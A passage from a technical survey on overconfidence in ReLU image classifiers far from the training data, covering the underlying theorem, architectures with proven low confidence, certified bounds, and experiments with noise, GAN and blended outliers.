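The formula also gives the distance at which confidence becomes high. With ten classes, equal offsets and nine logits whose slopes are all $s$ below the largest logit's slope, confidence reaches 99.9% when $\beta s$ is about 9.1. This happens at $\beta = 9.1$ for $s = 1$ and at $\beta = 9{,}100$ for $s = 0.001$. Training can therefore move the overconfident region outward by making the slopes more alike, which is why some experiments scale inputs up and record the factor at which confidence becomes high.

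The same result holds for rays that start at any point $c$, such as a training image, because replacing $x$ by $x - c$ only changes the offsets in the first layer.

The proof holds for any weights that meet the condition, however they were trained, so adding a loss term can change the conclusion only if the resulting network violates the condition. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, contrast this with a result by Xu and colleagues, who analyse gradient descent and show that the ReLU networks it produces become linear along every direction from the origin.

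### Temperature scaling, thresholds and an extra class

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 1000$, a gap of 10 between two logits shrinks to 0.01 and the two classes become almost equally likely. But the gap keeps growing along the ray, so the confidence still tends to 1 for any fixed $T$. If the offsets are equal, the scaled classifier reaches the same confidence $T$ times as far out. Hein and colleagues add that a well-known detector based on temperature scaling first moves each input in the direction that raises its confidence, which doesn't help here.

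Rejecting inputs whose confidence is below a threshold fails for the same reason. If the threshold is low enough to accept a clear handwritten 7 with a confidence of 0.9999, then along almost every ray the classifier also accepts every input beyond some distance. Raising the threshold rejects real images before it rejects these distant inputs.

Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. That is true of detectors that treat higher confidence as a sign of familiarity. But a detector could instead reject logit gaps larger than any on real images, and by the same theorem it would catch almost every input far enough away. It would still miss many inputs at intermediate distances, because the gap grows continuously and passes through the normal range first.

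Adding a class for "none of these" doesn't remove the problem either, because the theorem applies to all $K+1$ rows that the network then has in each polytope. If the extra class has the steepest logit along a ray, high confidence in it is correct, but a regular class may have a steeper one. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) also note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that nothing guarantees that the extra class has the highest logit far from the data.

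### When two rows can be identical

If all $K$ rows are identical in an unbounded polytope, the gaps between the logits and the confidence stay constant however far the input moves within it. If the offsets are also equal, the prediction is uniform. If only some classes tie for the steepest logit, the confidence still does not approach 1, and a two-way tie with equal offsets gives a limit of 0.5. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) makes the point about ties but still calls high confidence far from the data "likely inevitable". Hein and colleagues find it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network has identical rows unless its output is constant, and they leave open how training could enforce identical rows.

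An original example, which does not come from these papers, shows why training is unlikely to produce them. A classifier with two classes and one input number has the logit gap

$$g(x) = \max\{0,x+1\} - 2\max\{0,x\} + \max\{0,x-1\}$$

The gap rises from 0 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=0$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. To the right of 1, all three units are on and their slopes add up to $1-2+1=0$, so the gap stays at 0. The classifier therefore gives both classes a probability of 0.5 everywhere outside the interval from $-1$ to 1. This shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can give a uniform prediction at any distance from the training points.

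If the coefficient of the first term is 1.01 instead of 1, the gap to the right of 1 becomes $0.01(x+1)$. At $x = 10$ the gap is 0.11, which gives a confidence of 0.53. At $x = 1{,}000$ it is 10.01, and the confidence is 0.99996. On training outliers between 1 and 10, the OE penalty is at most 0.0015 above its minimum, so correcting the coefficient would barely reduce it, as with the slightly sloping logit in the previous section. Outliers placed further out would force a smaller error, but any remaining error would still produce high confidence at some greater distance, so training would have to make the terms cancel exactly.

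Depth provides another way to get identical rows. The function

$$g(x) = \max\{0,\; 1 - \max\{0,x\} - \max\{0,-x\}\}$$

has the same value as the first $g$ at every $x$, but it needs two hidden layers. If one of its inner coefficients changes from 1 to 1.01, the expression inside the outer ReLU is still negative for all $x$ beyond 1 or $-1$, and the ReLU outputs exactly 0. No cancellation is necessary, because the last hidden unit is off. A network with one hidden layer can't do this in all directions, since a unit that is off far out in one direction is on in the opposite direction, unless its input weights are zero or the direction runs exactly along its boundary.

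Meinke and colleagues found this behaviour in a trained image classifier. Its training method, which Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced in 2020, minimizes a computed upper bound on the confidence around outliers. In all the distant regions that Meinke and colleagues examined, every unit in the last hidden layer was off, and the confidence stayed low. So a useful classifier can violate the theorem's condition in a way that survives small changes to its weights. But Meinke and colleagues point out that the network may still become overconfident in some other direction.

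Low loss on outliers cannot guarantee either kind of identical rows. The following argument is also original. Take any trained network with one hidden layer, together with its training images, its outliers and the epsilon-balls around them. Choose a direction $w$ and a number $b$ larger than $\langle w,u\rangle$ for every such input $u$. Then add the unit $\max\{0,\langle w,x\rangle - b\}$ to the logit of class 7 with a large positive weight. The unit outputs zero on all these inputs, so the loss doesn't change, and its gradient with respect to the unit's weights is zero. But along any ray with $\langle w,x\rangle > 0$ the unit eventually switches on, and with a large enough weight the logit of class 7 grows fastest. Adding outliers doesn't help as long as they lie in a bounded region, since a larger $b$ always exists. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Hein and colleagues use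 for all their models, would gradually shrink such a unit, so ordinary training may well not end with one.

A ReLU network's outputs at finitely many points don't determine its outputs between them either. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that for any finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, there are two different ReLU networks, each with three hidden units, that agree on all of them. They fit triangular bumps like the one above into the gaps between the points. But for networks built from analytic functions such as the sigmoid, they prove that the outputs at almost any choice of $2q+1$ points determine the whole function, where $q$ is the number of parameters. This requires the outputs to be known exactly.

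### Which layers the theorem covers

The theorem requires a network that is piecewise affine up to its logits, which includes ReLU and leaky ReLU networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling. Batch normalization rescales each feature with the mean and variance of the current batch during training, but at test time it uses stored values and is a fixed affine map, so it also meets the requirement. Rashid and colleagues therefore warn that batch normalization bounds the logits on the training set but not on test inputs far from it.

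The theorem doesn't cover networks with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input. If the activations grow along a ray as $\beta u + c$, the normalized activations converge to a fixed vector that depends only on $u$, provided the entries of $u$ are not all equal. The logits then converge too, and Rashid and colleagues conclude that such networks don't reach arbitrarily high confidence far from the training points. According to *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025), a single layer normalization layer is enough to prevent this.

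Bounded logits can still give very high confidence. A normalized vector with 512 entries has length √512 ≈ 22.6. If it feeds directly into the last layer and the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by up to 22.6 before the offsets are added, which is enough for near-certainty in one class over the other.

The proof also fails for attention, the main operation in transformers, because attention is not piecewise affine. It computes a weighted average over pieces of the input, with weights given by a softmax of products between those pieces. The conclusion may still hold for attention without normalization, because scaling the input by $\beta$ multiplies the products by $\beta^2$. This usually concentrates all the weight on one piece, and the output then grows in proportion to $\beta$ again. But transformers normally combine attention with layer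 normalization, so this argument does not directly apply to them.

Rocha and colleagues warn that the theorem does not automatically extend to smooth activations such as GELU. A single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and goes to zero on the other, which suggests that a GELU network should diverge on one side only, but the network they measured diverged on both. This is less surprising given that hidden units can have negative input weights, so some of them grow in the negative direction.

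### Architectures with a proof of low confidence

Proving low confidence far from the data requires changing the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove it for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points. With ten classes, width parameter $\gamma=1$ and coefficients that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 at any input more than 2.64 from all training points. Meinke and Hein keep the ReLU network but blend its output with the uniform prediction according to two density models, one for the labelled data and one for the outliers. Both are mixtures of Gaussians, and every outlier Gaussian is wider than every Gaussian for the labelled data, so the outlier density dominates far away. Their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class probability exceeds $(1+\epsilon)/K$.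 *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond, restates a related theorem for a density model on the features of a ReLU network. If the rows of the linear part in each polytope are linearly independent, the features go to infinity along almost every ray, so the density goes to zero. Meinke and colleagues use a second network, the discriminator, to estimate whether an input is in-distribution, and allow it only negative output weights. Its last hidden layer can't output negative numbers, so if any of these outputs grows along a ray, the discriminator's logit goes to minus infinity and the joint prediction becomes uniform. Rashid and colleagues instead make the logit of the extra class a positively weighted sum of squared features, which outgrows the ordinary logits wherever the features grow.

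### The bounded range of pixel values

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to valid images, because these lie in a bounded box. If an image contains a fully white pixel, scaling the image up at all takes it outside the box, so the theorem's conclusion about the ray through that image applies only to invalid images.

The result of Arora and colleagues implies that some ReLU network is confident near the training images and gives uniform predictions in the rest of the box. It is not yet known whether training finds such a network.

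A classifier can also force every input into the box by clipping each pixel value $t$ to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping equals $\max\{0,t\}-\max\{0,t-1\}$, so a classifier that clips its inputs is still a ReLU network. Far along any ray, the clipped pixels stop changing, and so do the logits. If the ray's direction has no zero entries, the confidence there is whatever the network assigns to an image whose pixels are all 0 or 1. Clipping therefore keeps the confidence from converging to 1 but doesn't make it low.

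The bounded input range also limits how much a small error on the outliers can grow, because a slight slope produces a large logit gap only over a long distance. A network can therefore generalize well from outliers to the rest of a polytope inside the box and still give almost certain predictions far outside the box.

### How quickly confidence can rise around an outlier

Close to a training outlier, an elementary bound holds. Suppose the classifier gives the uniform prediction at an outlier $z$, so all its logits are equal there. Suppose also that within a distance $r$ of $z$ no difference between two logits changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Then the leading logit is at most $Lr$ above each of the others, and the confidence anywhere within $r$ is at most

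$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-Lr}}$$

With ten classes, the bound is 0.23 for $Lr=1$, 0.45 for $Lr=2$ and 0.94 for $Lr=5$. If the logits at $z$ are not quite equal, their largest gap has to be added to $Lr$.

The limit on $L$ is strict for an epsilon-ball, where all pixels can change at once. Within a single polytope, the largest change in a logit difference is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixel values. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the absolute slopes can sum to at most 3.3 if $Lr$ is to stay at or below 1. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average absolute slope can be at most 0.0011. If the average is 0.01, $Lr$ is 9.2 and the bound is 0.999, which is too high to be useful.

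ACET never computes $L$, and the points that PGD finds certify nothing about the rest of the ball. Meinke and colleagues note that an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case confidence, while a certificate gives an upper bound. If the highest confidence PGD finds in a ball is 0.11, the true maximum can be anywhere from 0.11 to 1, and later authors have found more confident points with stronger attacks.

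Computing the true maximum is impractical. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that exact verification of ReLU networks is computationally hard, and that certified methods instead compute a larger set that contains every output the network can produce on the ball. The simplest such method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer, as if all units could reach their limits independently. An upper limit on all the logit gaps then replaces $Lr$ in the bound above.

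The two forms of the triangular bump compute the same function, but interval bounds are tight for only one of the networks. The gap is 0 at $x=3$ and for 0.3 on either side, so the true maximum confidence there is 0.5. In the version with one hidden layer, the outputs of the three units lie between 3.7 and 4.3, between 2.7 and 3.3, and between 1.7 and 2.3. Interval bounds therefore give an upper limit of $4.3 - 2\times 2.7 + 2.3 = 1.2$ for the gap and 0.77 for the confidence. In the version with two hidden layers, the expression inside the outer ReLU lies between $-2.3$ and $-1.7$, so the output is 0 and the confidence bound is exactly 0.5.

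This is why methods with guarantees optimize the bound directly during training. Meinke and colleagues apply interval bounds to their discriminator, which has one output, instead of to all the differences between $K$ logits. If the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the input is in-distribution stays below $q$ throughout a ball, the confidence of the joint classifier stays below $1/K + q(K-1)/K$. With ten classes and $q = 0.1$, that is 0.19. The bound doesn't depend on the class network, so that network can have any architecture.

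A verifier can also be run on an ACET network after training. Meinke and colleagues report that Berrada and colleagues obtained some guarantees this way, but that training on interval bounds gave significantly better ones.

### How little of the image space the balls cover

Even a perfect certificate for every training ball would leave almost all of the image space uncertified. By the calculation used earlier for MNIST, an epsilon-ball of radius 0.3 fills at most $0.6^{3072}$ of the box of CIFAR images, which is less than $10^{-681}$. For CIFAR-10, Hein and colleagues train for 100 passes through 50,000 images, with one noise image for each training image, which gives about 5 million balls. Together these fill less than $10^{-674}$ of the box.

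Using larger balls would not solve this. A ball centred on a uniformly grey image would need a radius of 0.4999 to fill half of the box. At a radius of 0.5 it would fill the whole box, including all the training images, and the penalty would penalize high confidence on them too.

The balls around two independent images of uniform noise overlap only if no pixel value differs by more than 0.6, which has a probability of $0.84^{3072}$, or about $10^{-233}$. The blurred noise that Hein and colleagues use varies less from pixel to pixel, so overlap is more likely there, but this calculation doesn't give the probability. Low confidence on a new image of uniform noise is therefore a case of generalization, as is low confidence anywhere between the balls.

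Statistical theory guarantees this kind of generalization only on average. Sarangi and colleagues consider ReLU networks of a fixed size with bounded parameters and a target network from the same family. If another network in the family agrees with the target on enough random samples, then with high probability the mean squared difference between the two is small over the distribution the samples come from. The number of samples needed grows as the number of layers times $q \ln q$, where $q$ is the number of parameters. For ten layers and a million parameters, that product is 138 million, which must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant. A small average difference also doesn't rule out rare large errors. If two networks differ by 10 in one logit on a millionth of the inputs and agree on all others, the root mean squared difference is only 0.01. Yet an error of 10 in one logit can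 turn a uniform prediction over ten classes into a confidence of 0.9996, and an attack that maximizes confidence searches for such inputs.

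## Experiments with noise and other synthetic outliers

Low loss on the training outliers doesn't determine a classifier's confidence on other inputs, so researchers have to measure how far the effect of noise training extends. Hein and colleagues did this for CEDA and ACET on four image datasets. Other researchers have used noisy training images, images from a generative network, and blends of training examples as outliers.

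### How Hein and colleagues tested CEDA and ACET

Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes). For each dataset, they trained one classifier normally, one with CEDA and one with ACET. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks for the rest. All twelve classifiers trained for 100 passes through the data with the same weight decay. Weight decay alone reduces overconfidence, so the normally trained classifiers were a strong baseline.

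The noise is the same blurred mixture of pixel-shuffled training images and uniform noise on which the ordinary classifiers were overconfident. Shuffling keeps the mix of light and dark values but destroys every shape. A Gaussian filter with a width between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels then replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which reduces the contrast. For uniform noise, the typical deviation from mid-grey falls from 0.29 to about 0.08 at width 1.0 and to about 0.03 at width 2.5. A final stretch to full contrast keeps the images from being almost flat grey, and they look more like soft blobs than television static.

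Both methods used $\lambda = 1$, and ACET used $\epsilon = 0.3$. The test attack took 200 PGD steps of size 0.0075, compared with 40 during ACET training. A pixel could therefore travel up to five times the radius, which let the attack reverse direction and explore other parts of the ball. The test attack otherwise matched the training attack, using the same ball, objective and type of starting noise.

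Hein and colleagues also tested on real images from other datasets. The MNIST classifiers received images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten letters (EMNIST) and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The other classifiers received house numbers, CIFAR photographs, classroom photographs from LSUN, and a subset of ImageNet that excludes classes resembling those of CIFAR-10. On each set, the test errors of the three classifiers were within one percentage point of each other.

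The table gives the mean maximal confidence and the AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, CEDA | Confidence, ACET | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, CEDA | AUROC, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.986 | – | – | – |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.654 | 0.373 | 0.239 | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| | EMNIST letters | 0.821 | 0.787 | 0.752 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.912 |
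| | Grey CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.031 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| | Adversarial examples | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.854 | 0.358 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.978 | – | – | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.732 | 0.551 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.730 | 0.527 | 0.414 | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
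| | Classrooms | 0.722 | 0.364 | 0.148 | 0.945 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| | ImageNet part | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.368 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| | Noise | 0.720 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 1.000 |
| | Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 | – | – | – |
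| | SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| | Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| | ImageNet part | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.859 |
| | Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| | Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |
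| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.734 | 0.728 | – | – | – |
| | SVHN | 0.570 | 0.290 | 0.234 | 0.710 | 0.874 | 0.912 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.560 | 0.547 | 0.530 | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.720 |
| | Classrooms | 0.592 | 0.581 | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.698 |
| | ImageNet part | 0.531 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.744 | 0.749 | 0.752 |
| | Noise | 0.614 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.672 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.998 |
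| | Adversarial examples | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.863 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.267 |

Hein and colleagues report no spread across training runs, so differences of about 0.01 may be chance.

### Noise and adversarial noise

On new noise images, CEDA and ACET both lowered the average confidence to its minimum on all four training sets. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.825 to 0.100. The test images were generated in the same way as the training noise, so this result shows only that the effect extends to new samples of the same kind of noise.

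ACET lowered confidence on adversarial noise far more than CEDA did. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with CEDA had an average confidence of 0.985 on these images, compared with 1.000 for the ordinary classifier. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the CEDA classifier also accepted 98% of the attacked noise images. Even after training on about 5 million noise images, it therefore still had a confident point within 0.3 of nearly every new one. ACET lowered the average confidence to 0.112 and the share of accepted images to 0.8%. Hein and colleagues show several attacked noise images, and none resembles a picture from CIFAR-10.

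A low average confidence can hide a few images on which the attack fully succeeded. *Supplement to “Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data”* includes histograms of the individual confidences. For the classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, the attack on a noise image either reached 100% confidence or left it at the minimum of 0.010. An average of 0.013 therefore means that about 0.3% of the images reached full confidence. The threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-100 images also accepted 0.3% of the attacked noise images. The attack on the CEDA classifier succeeded on about 98% of the images.

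MNIST is an exception, because CEDA alone already resisted the attack. CEDA's average confidence on adversarial noise was 0.102 and it accepted 0.2% of the attacked images, compared with 0.162 and 4.2% for ACET. Hein and colleagues remark that confident points near noise are very hard to generate for both trained MNIST classifiers, but they do not explain why CEDA did better.

PGD may also have missed confident points near the MNIST noise images. If every unit in the last hidden layer is off at a noise image, the gradient is zero and PGD can't leave its starting point, even if the network is confident elsewhere in the ball. The MNIST result alone doesn't show whether this happened.

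### Real images that the classifiers never trained on

Noise training did not noticeably lower the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on photographs of other objects. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 0.764 with ordinary training, 0.761 with CEDA and 0.764 with ACET. Results were similar for the classroom and ImageNet photographs. CIFAR-100 images show no objects from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, yet all three classifiers accepted about 71% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

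The CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on the house numbers in SVHN fell from 0.800 to 0.327 with CEDA and to 0.263 with ACET, and the share of house numbers accepted fell from 78% to 15% and 12%. One possible explanation for these large drops is that a house number on a plain wall consists mostly of smooth patches of colour, so it resembles blurred noise more than a photograph of a classroom does. Hein and colleagues didn't test this and observe only that confidence is harder to lower on images whose structure resembles that of the training images.

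The results for the SVHN classifier, whose classes are digits, support that observation. ACET lowered its confidence on classroom photographs from 0.722 to 0.148, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ACET had a confidence of 0.745 on the same kind of photographs. Whether noise training helps against an outlier thus depends on how the outlier compares with the classifier's own classes. The classroom photographs alone are not enough to determine how similar the outlier is to the noise.

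ACET also lowered confidence more than CEDA on most real images where either method helped. Hein and colleagues attribute this to the optimized noise images, which are more informative for training than sampled ones. Optimized images can also have textures that sampled noise never has, so ACET trains on more varied inputs.

Handwritten letters remained difficult for the MNIST classifiers, with an average confidence of 0.752 even after ACET. Some of this confidence is correct, since the letters "o" and "i" can look exactly like 0 and 1. In the supplement, the most confident predictions on the letters "a" to "d" are for examples that resemble digits. ACET still gives these a confidence of 99.99% or more, which the supplement calls justified. But these few examples can't account for an average of 0.752 over the whole alphabet, which suggests that the classifier is also confident about many letters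 that don't look like digits.

The result was clearer for the grey photographs. The ordinary MNIST classifier reached 99.60% confidence on one of them, while the highest confidence after ACET was 40.41%. The ACET classifier still did not separate the photographs from the real digits perfectly, because its lowest confidence on a digit was 26.80%. That digit was hard to read, like most of the digits with the lowest confidence.

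### Adversarial examples

Hein and colleagues also attacked test images from the classifiers' own classes, using 80 PGD steps with $\epsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST and $\epsilon = 0.1$ for the other datasets. Neither CEDA nor ACET trains on these attacked images, and CEDA had little effect on the results.

ACET lowered the average confidence on adversarial examples from 1.000 to 0.369 for SVHN and from 0.999 to 0.854 for MNIST. Hein and colleagues call this side effect unexpected, because adversarial examples lie close to real images and ACET trains the classifier to have low confidence far from real images. They had still hoped for it, since adversarial examples also fall outside the distribution of natural images.

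The improvement does not make confidence a reliable detector of attacks. The AUROC for separating clean from attacked images was 0.778 on SVHN, 0.512 on CIFAR-10 (no better than guessing), and 0.267 on CIFAR-100. The size of the effect on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. The main paper gives an average confidence of 0.633 after ACET, but the supplement describes all three CIFAR-10 classifiers as very confident on adversarial examples and the change as very small.

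### Training images with added noise

Hendrycks and colleagues tried another kind of synthetic outlier, images distorted with noise, in Outlier Exposure. The classifier quickly memorized the statistical pattern of the distortion and detected new outliers no better than before. They also write that adding Gaussian noise to training images does not teach a classifier to recognize unseen kinds of outliers when the training data are complex. They give no numbers for these attempts, so only the direction of the result can be compared with the table above.

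The kind of noise is one likely reason for the difference. The classifier has to be certain about a clean photograph of a dog and uncertain about a noisy copy that still shows the dog, so it can only use the copy's roughness to distinguish them. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar in a natural photograph, but independent noise makes them differ, so a small filter that subtracts one pixel from the next is enough to detect the distortion. A classifier that relies on this cue learns nothing about clean photographs of unfamiliar objects.

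Blurring removes most of this cue. Neighbouring values in uniform noise have a correlation of about 0.78 after a Gaussian filter of width 1.0, and about 0.96 after one of width 2.5. The classifiers of Hein and colleagues therefore had to use some other property of the noise, such as the absence of edges and shapes, which some smooth real images may share.

The choice of test images matters at least as much. Averaged over the four collections of real images, the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 0.859 with ordinary training to 0.886 with CEDA. House numbers account for the entire gain, and the average over the other three collections fell from 0.862 to 0.856. Hendrycks and colleagues test CIFAR-10 classifiers on textures, scenes, classrooms, house numbers and CIFAR-100, among others, so a method that helps only with house numbers would raise their average only a little.

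The two groups therefore disagree less than it first appears. Training on blurred noise did not help the CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of other objects, just as training on distorted images did not help in the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. The CEDA classifiers also seem to have memorized a narrow pattern, since they were highly confident on adversarial noise. Hein and colleagues included that test partly because it can reveal whether a classifier has adapted too closely to its training noise.

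### Images from a generative network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce outliers that look more like the training data than noise does. It trains a generator to make images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN together with a classifier so that the generated images lay near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier learned to give these images low confidence. They reported that for CIFAR classifiers, these generated images can be better training outliers than a real dataset like SVHN.

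Hendrycks and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' published code with a 40-layer residual network. They trained one classifier without outliers and one with the GAN, then fine-tuned the GAN-trained one with OE on real photographs from the web. They averaged the results over all their test collections and computed FPR95 with outliers as the positive class.

| Trained on | Measure | No outliers | GAN images | GAN images, then real photographs |
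|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| | AUROC | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| | AUPR | 51.1% | 59.0% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| | AUROC | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |
| | AUPR | 27.4% | 33.0% | 44.7% |

The AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting outliers. With one outlier for every five normal images, random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%.

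The GAN images improved the overall ranking slightly but raised the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 5 percentage points. This can happen because catching 95% of the outliers requires a confidence threshold above almost all of them, so a small group of very confident outliers can raise the FPR95 even when the overall ranking improves. Real photographs cut the FPR95 to less than a third of its value with GAN images.

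The comparison has some limits. The classifier in the last column had already trained on GAN images, so its results show how much real photographs add, not how the two kinds of outliers compare separately. Lee and colleagues had tuned a new classifier and GAN for each test collection, using samples from that collection, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues kept the default settings and tested a single classifier on everything. This is closer to practice, where nobody knows the outliers in advance, but it is a harder test than Lee and colleagues designed their method for. Finally, the GAN was an early type that could not reliably produce larger images or text, so Hendrycks and colleagues limited the comparison to CIFAR. Modern generators are far better, and these results don't show how outliers from them would perform.

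### Blends of training examples

Blending training images produces unfamiliar inputs without a generator. *On Mixup Training* (2019) studies mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of two random images and averages their labels with the same weights. An image that is 60% cat and 40% dog has targets of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, so the network is trained to be less confident between classes than on real images. Networks trained this way made fewer overconfident predictions on out-of-distribution images and random noise, although neither occurred in training. The study leaves adversarially perturbed inputs for later work.

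In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) blend the network's internal features instead of its input images. These features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, from which the final layer computes the logits. They first train a classifier in the ordinary way and continue well after it stops making errors on the training data. By then, the network typically shows a pattern called neural collapse, in which the features of each class cluster around their mean, and the class means are spread evenly around the overall mean, all at about the same distance $m$ from it.

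A blend of two class means, with weights $t$ and $1-t$, then lies closer to the overall mean than either class does. With $C$ classes its distance $r$ satisfies

$$r^2 = m^2\left[1 - 2t(1-t)\,\frac{C}{C-1}\right]$$

With ten classes, the label for an equal blend of two classes is 0.67 times as far from the uniform distribution, in Euclidean distance, as the label for a single class. For a blend with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is 0.89.

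In each later training step, Wang and colleagues blend pairs of features from different classes and treat the blends as outliers. They randomly assign each blend one of four target distances, all smaller than the typical distance of real images, and a loss pulls the blend towards that distance. A small additional output layer learns to predict which target each blend received, and another loss keeps the blends from pointing in the direction of any class. The algorithm rescales every blend to length 1 before measuring its distance, so the formula above motivates the method but doesn't exactly describe the features that the loss acts on.

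BootOOD has no loss term that pushes predictions toward uniform, so it is not low-confidence training in the strict sense. The final layer can still assign high confidence to short features. Suppose the leading logit in a ten-class classifier is 10 above the others. Shortening the features to two thirds of their length without changing their direction reduces the gap to 6.7, which still gives a confidence of 0.99. Feature length can therefore reveal an outlier that confidence misses.

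Wang and colleagues tested on outliers that resemble the training images. For CIFAR-10, these were images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, excluding overlapping classes. The best score for detecting outliers varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the length of the feature vector gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.892 for softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, the length of the feature vector gave 0.431, which is worse than guessing, while the entropy of the predicted probabilities gave 0.831. On ImageNet-200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, softmax confidence was best, at 0.842.

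Wang and colleagues report the best of five scores for each dataset. They state that they chose it on a validation set of in-distribution images only, which can't show how well a score separates outliers from those images. The headline results may therefore be somewhat optimistic. On CIFAR-10, BootOOD reached 0.924 with its best score, compared with 0.907 for a detector that uses the distance to the nearest training features and 0.915 for NECO, which also relies on neural collapse. Both of these detectors work on an ordinary trained classifier, and both did better than BootOOD with the softmax confidence.

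The comparison with real outliers is mixed. Wang and colleagues also report AUPR with in-distribution images as the positive class. On this measure, OE scored higher than BootOOD on CIFAR-10 (94.6% against 93.8%) and ImageNet-200 (70.5% against 68.2%), but lower on CIFAR-100 (83.8% against 84.9%). These gaps are much smaller than the gap between GAN images and real photographs in the earlier experiment, but the test outliers, networks and scores also differ, so the newer method may not be the reason.

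Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-100. The AUROC fell by 4.2% without the losses on the distance from the overall mean, by 2.6% without the initial phase of ordinary training, and by 0.7% without the loss on the direction. The blends thus contribute mainly through this distance.

### Random noise for calibration

Some researchers use noise to improve calibration, which is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the images it classifies with 0.7 confidence. Calibration usually refers to images from the classifier's own classes, but an overconfident classifier often has high confidence on outliers too.

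Ferianc et al. (*Navigating Noise*, 2024) added various kinds of noise during training. They found it difficult to improve accuracy and calibration at the same time, and the benefits of each kind of noise transferred poorly between domains. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (*Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, 2026) instead leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate model to estimate its uncertainty, using noise to determine the order of the training data. They report better results than earlier methods on a range of benchmarks.

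Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, train the network on Gaussian noise with random labels before training it on real images. They draw new noise and labels at every step, so the network has no pattern to memorize. Cross-entropy on random labels equals the OE penalty on average, so the pretraining amounts to OE on Gaussian noise without the classification term. A network that ignores its input and always predicts the uniform distribution is an ideal solution to this pretraining objective.

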